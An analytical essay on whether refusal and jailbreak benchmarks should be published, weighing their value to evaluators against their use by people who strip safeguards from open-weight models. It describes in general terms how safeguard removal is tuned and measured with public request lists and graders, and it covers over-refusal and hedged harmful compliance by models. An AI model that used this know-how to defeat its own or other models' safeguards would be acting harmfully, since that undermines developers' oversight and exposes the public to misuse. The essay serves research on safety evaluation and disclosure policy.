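# Should refusal and jailbreak benchmarks be public when they can guide safety removal?

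## What refusal and jailbreak benchmarks contain and who uses them

Developers train AI chat models to decline some requests, such as for help building a weapon or running a fraud. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that some harmful requests get through, while users complain that models turn down innocent ones. Researchers use benchmarks to test for both kinds of error. A refusal benchmark measures how often a model declines requests from a set of harmful ones, often with harmless look-alikes included. A jailbreak benchmark measures whether the model still declines when someone disguises or reframes a harmful request.

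Researchers publish many of these benchmarks in full, so anyone can download them, including people who want a model that never refuses. After altering a model, those people can test it on a public list of requests it should decline to see whether the change worked. This is the case for keeping the benchmarks, or parts of them, private.

That case rests on three claims:

1. People who remove safeguards use the public tests.
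2. Withholding the tests would slow those people down.
3. The slowdown would be worth more than what defenders and researchers lose by it.

Even if everyone who removes a model's safeguards uses a public benchmark, that doesn't show that withholding it would slow them much. It might delay them only by the afternoon it takes to write a hundred harmful requests of their own. And even if it delayed them by weeks, it might hinder the people who repair models more.

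### The parts of a release

A refusal or jailbreak benchmark has up to five parts, which a team can publish together or separately: harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, a grader, attack prompts and a ranking of models. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a response counts as a refusal or as harmful help. Attack prompts are prompts that have already got past some model's refusals. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes all five parts, but other releases include fewer.

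The harmful requests are mostly short and written to violate AI companies' usage policies. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 requests based on the policies of four companies. They cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violation, misinformation, harassment, and illegal activities, with the rest grouped as general harm. The benchmark reserves 100 requests for development and 410 for the final test, and its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the 410. Both sets are public, so the rule depends on good faith.

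A harmful request reveals much less than a harmful answer, since it names the help without supplying it. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) chose 313 requests in six categories that a person with internet access could each answer well within an hour, so that publishing a model's responses would create no new hazard. Mazeika and colleagues wanted some harder cases, so they added background text to 100 of their requests, making them so specific that a search engine is little use. One of the researchers searched for answers to 20 of these and found none, but found answers to half of 20 requests from an older test. They also removed anything from the background text that might have helped an attacker.

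Safe prompts that resemble harmful ones test whether a model refuses requests it should answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft or where to buy a can of Coke, that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones. It also includes 200 unsafe requests for contrast.

An attack prompt is a tool that has worked at least once, while a plain request only describes a goal. Chao and colleagues published their attack prompts because earlier studies had withheld such prompts and nobody could reproduce the results, and because developers can train models to resist them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) takes its 264 plain requests from a public set but keeps the attack prompts built on them private. MLCommons is an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. In its test, each plain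 request goes to a model once as it stands and once in disguise, and the score is the difference between the two results. Across eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones.

Finally, the ranking is meant to give everyone a score to improve. This is also how a score becomes an optimisation target, meaning a score that someone repeatedly adjusts a model to raise or lower. Chao and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and barred entrants from using the official grader inside their own methods, so that nobody would fit an entry to the grader's quirks.

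The question of whether a benchmark should be public may therefore have five answers. A team that publishes its requests and look-alikes but withholds its attack prompts still reveals something, but not the part closest to a working tool.

### Scoring a model

Take a test with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless look-alikes. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless ones that it declines. Here are three invented models:

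| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Handled correctly, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 92 | 6 | 186 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The second model scores best on the first column alone, but it is useless. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Including the harmless requests lowers its score to that of the model that answers everything. Chao and colleagues use a rougher check, flagging any new model or defence that leads to refusals on more than 90% of the harmless set.

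Over-refusal is a real fault in released models. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, an early chat model from Meta, fully refused 38% of their safe questions and partly refused another 21.6% with its original standing instructions. Meta dropped the instructions after that finding and other criticism, and the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%, a clear example of a public test helping to fix a model.

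People who remove safeguards from models can use the same table. They aim for the bottom row, and they can measure how far a model is from it with the same test developers use.

Even together, the two rates are only a loose guide to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, which don't measure how bad a failure is. They also weighted some refusal rates by how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, refused similar shares of requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%). After weighting by frequency, they estimated about one unsafe response per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hate.

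### Hedged compliance

Many responses are both a refusal and an answer, a possibility the table does not include. Röttger and colleagues used a middle category, partial refusal, for cases such as a model that declined to encourage harmful activities and then listed pleasant ways to kill time at an airport.

In hedged compliance, a model opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal and then supplies the content anyway. The term comes from *Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center's account of a pilot benchmark by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism. In nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 57% were full refusals and 15% were hedged compliance. A grader that checks only for an opening refusal could therefore put the refusal rate as high as 72%. Tech Against Terrorism warned that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating" in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press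 release that announced the results.

The simplest grader is keyword matching, which searches a response for stock phrases of refusal. It can mistake hedged compliance for refusal, and it can count rambling or empty responses as successful attacks because they contain no refusal, even though they give no help. Chao and colleagues found that keyword matching agreed with the majority view of three experts on 56% of 300 responses, while the best model-based graders agreed on about 90%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap for one set of attacks, which they scored as 96.0% successful by keyword matching and 2.7% successful with a grader that followed a written rubric. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses they reviewed merely restated the request.

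The rubric came from Souly and colleagues, whose grader combines three judgments:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the ratings for being specific and convincing run from 0 to 1. A response that does not refuse and gets 0.75 for being specific and 1 for being convincing scores 0.875. A vague and unconvincing response scores close to zero even if the model did not refuse. In a check against five human raters on 1,361 responses, this grader's harmfulness scores were about 0.01 too high on average on a scale of 0 to 1, while scores from keyword matching were 0.48 too high. Keyword matching also tended to rank the attack methods in the wrong order.

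However, if the grading model marks a hedged response as a refusal because of its first line, the formula's multiplication gives the response a score of zero, whatever follows that line. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate graders on such responses and found that many graders then in use handled these and other unusual cases badly. Maple and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring separately whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. A response that condemns the act and then explains how to do it still scores high for practical help.

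A list of requests is of little use without a reliable grader. Someone who tunes a model against keyword matching may end up with one that has only stopped using refusal phrases. People debating whether to publish the prompts tend to overlook the grader, which may deserve at least as much thought.

### Closed and open-weight models

A public test that exposes a weakness is most useful when someone can fix the weakness, which depends on how the model is distributed. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can quickly change, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. An open-weight model is a file of parameters that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter, and that nobody can recall. The developer can publish a better version and careful users may switch to it, but anyone who prefers the old one can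 keep it.

Chao and colleagues may have observed this difference. One attack prompt that had circulated widely on the web worked for 90% of their harmful requests on Vicuna, an open-weight model, and for none on two of OpenAI's closed GPT models. They thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against the prompt. This is limited evidence, since the prompt also failed on Llama 2, whose weights are open. A developer can evidently build in resistance before release, but it cannot add resistance to copies that people already hold.

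Safeguard removal means altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing. The result is called a stripped model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that safeguards on open-weight models are relatively easy to remove and that the spread of risk after release is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers now train these models to resist tampering, but that it is still hard to judge how well this works against real attackers. It also estimates from 2025 data that the best open-weight models are about a year behind the best closed ones, so a stripped model can be roughly as capable as the best closed models were a year earlier.

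### Who uses the tests

Developers use public tests less than one might expect. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues looked at 29 releases of leading models up to July 2024. Sixteen came with some safety results, and 11 of those relied at least partly on data that the developer had not disclosed. Large companies can write their own tests, but they also use public ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 team used JailbreakBench within two months of its first release.

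Independent evaluators fill some of the gap. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University ran five public tests, including HarmBench and XSTest, on 24 models and published the results. They had found no earlier reported results on any of the five tests for 13 of the models. An outside team could hardly have done this with tests it was not allowed to see. Tech Against Terrorism, another independent evaluator, wrote its own questions because it found no existing benchmark for terrorist misuse.

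Academics use the tests and also write most of them. SafetyPrompts catalogues 144 open safety datasets, a broader class than refusal tests, and for 69 of them every author worked at a university or non-profit. Company staff produced 30 without outside co-authors. The licences are mostly permissive, and only two datasets have a custom, more restrictive one, so in practice very little prevents anyone from using a published test for any purpose.

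Governments and regulators read the scores from these tests and sometimes run the tests themselves. Maple and colleagues designed theirs for use in procurement, release decisions and regulatory reporting. The Combating Terrorism Center says British and American government institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were released. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits.

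The last group is people who remove safeguards from models, and not all of them are criminals or hobbyists. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a team that considers refusals a danger to soldiers with legitimate questions. The team built three refusal tests, scored 31 public models, and then examined whether removing safeguards would solve the problem. This supports the first of the three claims, at least in the weak sense that people who remove safeguards want and use refusal tests. It is harder to reconcile with the second, because the team wrote the tests itself.

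## When publishing a security finding helps attackers more than defenders, in theory

If people who remove safety training from models can write their own tests, the harm from publishing a test depends on what they would use without it. Cryptographers and computer security researchers argued over similar questions long before chat models existed. Their arguments still shape the debate, but they depend on conditions that a refusal benchmark may not meet.

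### Secrets that can change

People who favour publication often appeal to a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in a French military journal in 1883. *La cryptographie militaire* lists six requirements for an army's cipher. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without trouble. He used "system" to mean the tables, codebooks and machines, not the key, which correspondents must be able to change at will. He reasoned that many officers need the system, any of them might lose it in battle, and an army can replace a key far more easily than a whole system. He also exposed weaknesses in ciphers that French military schools were then teaching, because he thought foreign enemies could easily exploit them.

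By the same reasoning, a developer should assume that attackers know the test. A model that is safe only while its test questions stay secret isn't safe. But Kerckhoffs was telling engineers what to assume when they design a system, and they can assume that the enemy has the plans without publishing them. His rule also requires the defender to keep a small secret, the key. An open-weight model has no such secret, because anyone who downloads the weights has the whole system, including its refusals, and the developer has no key to change.

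The best reply to Kerckhoffs is that secrecy is more useful when no stronger defense is available. The American law professor Peter Swire made this point about encryption itself in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He wrote that if mathematicians learned to factor very large numbers, a standard cipher would become weak and its users would have to fall back on hiding and deception. Safeguards on open-weight models are already weak in this sense, so perhaps secrecy could at least delay attackers.

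Kerckhoffs also addressed a version of that argument from some authorities, who held that a field cipher need only resist for three or four hours because orders soon become outdated. He answered that some messages matter for much longer, and that once an enemy has broken a key, they can immediately read every later message that uses it. Similarly, withholding a list of requests delays people only until someone writes and shares a replacement. Even before then, the delay helps only if a developer uses it, for example to make the next model harder to alter.

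### Attackers who can try again

Swire asked why programmers say "there is no security through obscurity" while soldiers hide their defences. His example of a hidden defence was a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser but is of little use once someone has survived it and posted its location online. Hiding works best when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and don't talk to each other. With mass-market software, attackers can buy or copy the program many times, ruin a few copies and share what they learn with hackers worldwide.

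An open-weight model suits this kind of attacker even better. The attacker can ask a private copy any number of questions, with no monitoring and no account that could be banned, and can therefore find out which questions the model refuses even if a list of them is withheld.

Swire's 2004 article develops the idea into a grid of four cases, outlined in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*:

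| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing changes little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: both sides gain | Military: keep secret |

The open-source case depends on three assumptions: disclosure gives attackers little or no help, it improves the design of defences, and it spreads those defences to other users. Swire thought at least one of these often fails in practice. I expect the first assumption to hold fairly well for a list of plain requests.

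A set of tested attack prompts helps attackers more, and new defences can't reach copies of an open-weight model that people refuse to update. The prompts are therefore closer to the information-sharing case, where the obvious policy is to give the material only to known defenders.

Critics soon answered Swire. The security specialist Adam Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought that estimating how much attackers learn from each attempt was harder than Swire allowed. He added that attackers need only enough of the relevant information, not all of it. Swire replied that, to the extent that this is true, there is less reason to withhold anything. Dave Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, rejected the comparison with physical security because people notice a stolen chair but may not notice a hacked computer. Similarly, developers of open-weight models get no signal when someone alters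 a copy, so they can't learn from the attack as Swire's defenders do. David Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that the debate treated disclosure as all or nothing, although its supporters don't want to disclose everything. Disclosing a benchmark need not be all or nothing either, since some of its five parts can be published without the others.

### Dangerous knowledge and who can repair the damage

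The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case for caution in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to guide a capable person. He also described attention hazards, which arise when someone draws attention to a potent possibility that is already known.

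A list of plain requests contains little dangerous data and few new ideas, since everyone knows that people might ask a chatbot about weapons. A collection of attack prompts is more useful to attackers, even when each prompt is already public somewhere. Maple and colleagues took theirs from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so publishing the set would have saved attackers the work of searching and sorting. Partly for this reason, they withheld the prompts, but they reported which broad families of attack worked best. That still draws some attention to the stronger methods, though readers would have to find or write the prompts themselves.

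Bostrom observed that the better defenders focus on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary, which is uncomfortable for anyone trying to write a good benchmark. But this matters only if attackers would otherwise be bad at finding those weaknesses, and Bostrom himself qualified the argument. He was listing possible harms without weighing them against the benefits of information, and he wrote that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist. Suppression can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considered rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that insiders use secrecy for personal advancement, which is a reason to be wary when a company wants to be the only judge of its own models.

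Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether arguments for publishing software flaws carry over to AI research. OpenAI had delayed the release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019. Critics had objected that attackers could build a similar model themselves and that defenders needed to study the threat, both familiar arguments in computer security.

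Shevlane and Dafoe judge a publication by asking whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. They also ask whether defenders would have known already, whether a good fix exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

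A software vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and computers install it automatically. But AI misuse often exploits something in society that nobody can patch. In one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no one would want to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication does more security harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

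A refusal benchmark differs somewhat from the case they had in mind, because the weakness it measures is in the model. The developer of a closed model can repair that weakness centrally, much as a company repairs its website. Open-weight models are closer to another of their examples, a 2003 paper on how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace master-keyed locks all over the world, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

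There must be very few people who can alter a language model's weights but can't write a hundred harmful requests, so publishing a list of such requests would enable few new attackers. Publishing attack prompts would enable many more, since anyone who can paste text can use one.

The main reply to Shevlane and Dafoe is that only the risk added to what people already face should count. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this argument about releasing model weights. They found existing research insufficient to establish the added risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps of their assessment: specify the threat, examine the existing risk and defences, give evidence of added risk, assess how hard the added risk is to defend against,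 and state the uncertainties. Few arguments for withholding a benchmark include evidence of added risk.

### Comparing a release with its best substitute

A simple model makes the comparison explicit:

extra harm = attempts × (success rate with the published item − success rate with the best substitute) × harm per success

All the numbers below are hypothetical.

| | Plain requests | Tested attack prompts |
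|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Success with the published item | 95% | 60% |
| Success with the best substitute | 94% | 20% |
| Extra successes | 10 | 400 |

For the plain requests, an attempt means trying to remove a model's safeguards, and the substitute for the public list is one that the person writes or borrows. Of the 1,000 people, 950 succeed with the public list, and 940 would have succeeded without it. An investigator might find that the public list was used to strip almost every one of these models, yet withholding it would have prevented only 10 cases.

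Publishing attack prompts makes a large difference to an attacker trying to get past the refusals of an intact model, who would otherwise have only the prompts they could invent. Data on software attacks point in the same direction, since *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* links full disclosure of flaws to faster and wider attacks.

But the 10 and the 400 aren't directly comparable, because an attack prompt may produce one harmful answer, while a stripped model can answer any number of requests from everyone who copies it. If one stripped model did 40 times as much harm as one successful attack prompt, the two releases would do equal harm. Someone who has a stripped model also has little use for attack prompts, so the 400 mostly concerns a different kind of misuse.

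The formula also assumes that publication doesn't change how many people try. If the public list attracted 100 more people, there would be 1,045 successes instead of 940, an increase of 105 rather than 10. A bare list of requests seems unlikely to attract anyone, but a famous collection of working attack prompts might.

The hardest choice is what to count as a substitute. Shevlane and Dafoe count what attackers could discover for themselves but exclude what other researchers might publish. They want each team to ask which decision it would like the whole field to make. Kapoor and Bommasani compare a release with the technology that already exists, which seems to include other teams' work. Suppose a rival team's public prompts succeed 55% of the time. A team that withholds its own prompts then prevents only 50 successes, although the field could prevent 400 if every team withheld theirs. Every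 team can reason that its own release hardly matters, so all of them publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe seem to have the stronger argument about attack prompts. Their rule makes much less difference for plain requests, because people can write their own whatever researchers agree to.

Defenders' gains need the same subtraction, which leaves less for large developers with tests of their own than for outside evaluators.

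### Tuning to a published score

Besides supplying requests, a public benchmark can guide the removal of refusals, because someone can alter a model, measure its refusal rate on the benchmark, and keep the changes that lower it. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle legitimate and harmful cybersecurity requests, says in its ethics statement that malicious actors could use the benchmark to study where models refuse, though it calls this unlikely.

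People can improve a score without getting what they wanted. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

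David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four ways in which this happens, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a short account of them. All four can affect a refusal score:

- **Regressional:** the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. A model that answers every request on a list may owe part of its score to luck, and do somewhat worse on new requests.
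- **Extremal:** hard optimisation leads outside the range where the measure was informative. Someone who keeps altering a model to remove its last few refusals may damage it, so that it answers everything badly.
- **Causal:** changing the measure doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may be better on average because they are informative, although padding an answer doesn't improve it. A model that has only stopped using refusal phrases is another case.
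- **Adversarial:** someone games the measure, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) puts it in summarising the same work. Developers can do this too. Maple and colleagues warn that a model may learn to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless.

How much damage the optimisation does depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. Write the score as:

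score = true success + gap

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how common very large gaps are between the measure and the true goal. If such gaps are rare enough, the highest scores still go mostly to models that really succeed, but if they are common, those scores go increasingly to models with large gaps. They call it weak Goodhart when further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong Goodhart when it is harmful. Their result describes a measure that can rise without limit, whereas a refusal rate can't fall below zero. Once a stripped model refuses nothing on the list, the score offers no further guidance about requests outside it.

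This limits how much a public list helps people who remove safeguards. If an alteration tuned on one set of harmful requests works on nearly all others, a homemade list will do just as well. If it works only on the requests used for tuning, the public list will mislead the people using it. The public list helps most between these extremes, when its wide coverage reveals refusals on subjects they would not have thought to check.

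### How far the software comparison goes

Much of the case for publishing benchmarks comes from software security, so it matters what each part of a benchmark corresponds to there.

| Part of the benchmark | Nearest software counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Test cases | A request samples an endless range of wordings and topics, and anyone can write another without technical knowledge |
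| Harmless look-alikes | Regression tests, which check that a fix has broken nothing else | People disagree about which requests are harmless |
| Attack prompts | Exploit code | One prompt may work on models from several developers, and a repair may not stop a reworded version |
| Grader | Debugging signal | A grader gives a verdict without locating the fault, and the verdict may be wrong |
| Ranking | Security advisory | An advisory usually names a flaw and a remedy, while a ranking may only show which model is weakest |

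Attack prompts are enough like exploit code to justify similar caution, but the usual way of disclosing software flaws works less well for them. A researcher who finds a software flaw can report it to the maker and publish after a fix or a deadline. If an attack prompt works on several companies' models, telling only one company leaves the others exposed. Even telling all of them doesn't protect open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

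It is harder to tell whether publishing the grader would help attackers more than defenders. Maple and colleagues found that their model-based judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, so someone using them to check whether a model's safeguards were gone could stop too soon. A reliable grader would be more useful to that person, mainly because it saves time. One person can read 100 responses in an afternoon, but 50 rounds of tuning with 100 responses each produce 5,000. If the grader were withheld, only someone who couldn't get an ordinary chat model to mark the responses would have to read them all.

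## What stripped open-weight models show about the use of public tests

People who remove safeguards use public lists of harmful requests, both to tune altered models and to score them. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), for instance, draws its requests from six such lists. This evidence is enough to accept the first of the three claims for researchers, who publish their methods. People who strip models for the public to download explain less, though some clearly measure refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found a distributor advertising a model that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The distributor needed a list to get that figure, but could have written one privately.

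The second claim, that withholding the tests would slow these people down, is harder to check because the lists are already public and nobody can see how people would manage without them. But researchers can get a clue by testing finished models on requests that their makers are unlikely to have used.

### How many stripped models there are

Most counts of uncensored models come from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets in public folders called repositories. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched it for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some of these models may never have lost safeguards. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 models using a wider definition that includes models that never had safeguards. *Uncensored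 Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 repositories associated with safeguard removal. Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit behind the terrorism benchmark, counted more than 29,000 repositories that advertise uncensored or unprotected models, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026).

These numbers differ mainly because the researchers counted different things, and the breakdown in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* is more useful than any of the totals:

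| Type of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 | 28% |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 66% |
| Merges of several models | 547 | 4% |
| Harmful datasets | 178 | 1% |

A compressed copy is a smaller version of an existing model that runs on cheaper hardware. Its maker doesn't need a list of harmful requests, because the copy will answer them if the original does. So a secret benchmark would not directly affect the people behind about two thirds of these repositories.

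The downloads are even more concentrated. Sokhansanj found that five accounts served 60.6% of the tracked downloads and 20 accounts served 85.8%. Several of the largest accounts mostly repackage models, and the rest of the trade seems to depend on a fairly small number of experienced producers. Withholding tests would make much difference to the supply only if it slowed those producers, who are probably among the people best able to write their own tests. Lin and colleagues found that some producers also tune models on harmful datasets that other people have shared, which a benchmark team can't withhold.

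The evidence on how much harm these models do is patchy. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications running on uncensored models, for purposes that included sexual role-play and writing malicious code, and 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. The Express Tribune reported that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups had used the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. But nobody can monitor private copies, so a lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

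### Results on new questions

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, published in July 2026, incidentally tests whether safeguard removal carries over to unfamiliar questions. Each response answered a single question with no follow-up. Two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safeguards, and the group reported that they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The pilot's questions were new, and third parties had made both stripped models before it began, so the makers are unlikely to have tuned the models on those questions. The models still complied almost fully. If the makers used a list of questions to remove refusals, the effect seems to have extended well beyond that list.

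This evidence is limited because two models are a very small sample, and nobody outside the teams that made them knows how they were tuned. New questions can also closely resemble old ones. Public benchmarks have included requests about weapons for years, and a model tuned on those requests might well answer a new question about explosives while still refusing on subjects the benchmarks don't cover.

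The intact models were not very strict either. Full refusals made up 57% of all responses, so if every model received the same number of questions, the 25 intact models fully refused about 61% of theirs on average. Stating a research purpose raised compliance from 17% to 42% without changing the technical content. An ordinary model would also have answered some of the questions that the stripped models answered.

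The source, Tech Against Terrorism, also wants governments to treat the circulation of stripped models as a major national-security concern, and its executive director, Adam Hadley, campaigns on the issue. This advocacy is a reason to have other people check the grading, but less of a reason to distrust the result on this point, since Hadley's case doesn't depend on whether public benchmarks helped anyone strip the models.

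A larger run in October 2026 covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, including every stripped one, but the bar for passing was high. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave a single complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. A model that refused everything else could still fail, so the stripped models' failures are weak evidence of how thoroughly they had lost their safeguards.

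The more informative result is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that scored 97 out of 100 with its safeguards and about 3 without them, The Express Tribune reported. The original refused nearly everything, which largely rules out the possibility that it was already lax before its safeguards were removed. This is still only one model, and the pilot had been public for three months by then, though it seems unlikely that anyone used that time to tune an old Llama model on questions about terrorism.

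Sokhansanj provides better evidence, using a test of 50 unsafe requests that avoided the well-known benchmark suites in case people had used those to strip the models. Most of the requests were plain, and only three attempted a jailbreak. On average, the 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and five unmodified models with 19.2%. Compliance didn't depend on a model's size. A model graded the responses. On a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj's own reading 99.7% of the time when the only choice was between compliance and non-compliance, so grading error probably explains little of the gap.

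The five unmodified models were not the originals of all 20 modified ones, so this isn't a before-and-after test. One of the five was also unusually lax and complied with 39% of requests. Even so, a difference of about 60 percentage points on requests chosen to be unfamiliar makes it unlikely that removal works only on the list used for tuning.

The remaining 20% of the modified models' responses may matter more for the argument about secrecy. About 3% of all responses were errors or nonsense, which leaves roughly 17% that were refusals or close to it. Refusal rates varied by subject. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as help with fraud, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, while compliance with requests for biased or stereotyped content rose least. Sokhansanj suggests that people who strip models may not make bias a priority.

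If that is right, the subjects covered during tuning make some difference, and a broad public list could reveal refusals that a hasty homemade one would miss. But it would mostly help people who want a model to answer everything, since someone who wants help with fraud has little reason to care whether the model still refuses to write a racist joke.

### From these results to the second claim

None of this shows that people managed without public lists, and they may well have used one every time. The argument against the second claim is less direct. If tuning on a public list also removes refusals to questions that other people wrote later, then tuning on a homemade list should remove most refusals to the questions on the public list. The public list would be convenient but replaceable, much like the one in the earlier hypothetical example.

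Since 2023, researchers have found that very few examples are enough to remove most of a model's refusals. Sokhansanj cites a team that needed only 100 hand-picked examples to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously rejected. Someone who can write 100 examples would therefore lose little if HarmBench's 510 requests were hidden.

Writing unsafe requests doesn't take special skill either. Sokhansanj needed test questions that weren't already in circulation, so a chat model drafted them and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. The test requests also had to be clear and cover a range of subjects, but someone who only wants a model to stop refusing can use requests that are less clear and less varied.

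Existing lists cannot be recalled, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep it and pass it on. A new secrecy policy could cover only future lists, and those would be worth hiding only if they contained something the old ones lack, such as requests in a field that nobody had tested before. Tech Against Terrorism's questions might qualify, but the stripped models it tested complied with almost all of them anyway.

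The best counterargument is that these results come from models that were fairly easy to strip. If developers succeed in training models to resist tampering, removing the safeguards may take many more attempts, each of which will need checking. A broad list with a reliable grader would then save much more labour than it does today. The share of stripped models based on Phi, a family from Microsoft, fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025 although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. This may be a small sign of such resistance, and Sokhansanj thinks Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but people may also have just preferred other models.

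So the case for secrecy could get stronger as safeguards improve. It would be strongest for graders and for requests on neglected subjects, but still weak for more plain requests about weapons and fraud.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared how the same stripped models answer public requests and matching requests kept private. This gap is surprising because people often assert that public benchmarks help with safeguard removal.

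*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) came closest to measuring the effect of publication. It tested stripped models on 972 requests from four public benchmarks and a collection of malicious-code requests compiled by its author. In one model family, the comparison between an older and a newer release reversed depending on the source of the requests. The sources also differed in subject, so the reversal can't be attributed to publication. It is mainly a warning that two sets of requests can give opposite answers for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

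A proper comparison would need new requests that match the public ones in subject, wording and severity. It would also need the original model as well as the stripped one, because the new requests might just be easier to answer. Here is how the results might look, with invented compliance rates:

| | Public requests | New private requests | Public minus private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 15% | −5 points |
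| Stripped model | 98% | 85% | +13 points |

In this example, the original model complies slightly more often with the new requests than with the public ones, but the stripped model complies less often with the new ones. The difference between the two gaps is 18 points, which would suggest that whoever stripped the model had fitted it partly to the public list. A difference close to zero would mean that the removal worked equally well on both. That seems more likely given how stripped models have done on new questions, but Sokhansanj didn't also run the 20 modified models on a public list. They scored 80% on the new questions and might have scored 82% or 99% on a public list, so the result doesn't show whether they were fitted to one.

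Even this experiment would leave part of the second claim untested. A large gap would show that the public list had shaped the result, but not that a homemade list would have done worse. We also can't tell from a finished model how long it took to make. People tend to upload the attempts that worked, so anyone who studies only uploaded models will miss the people who gave up, including any who did so because they lacked a good test.

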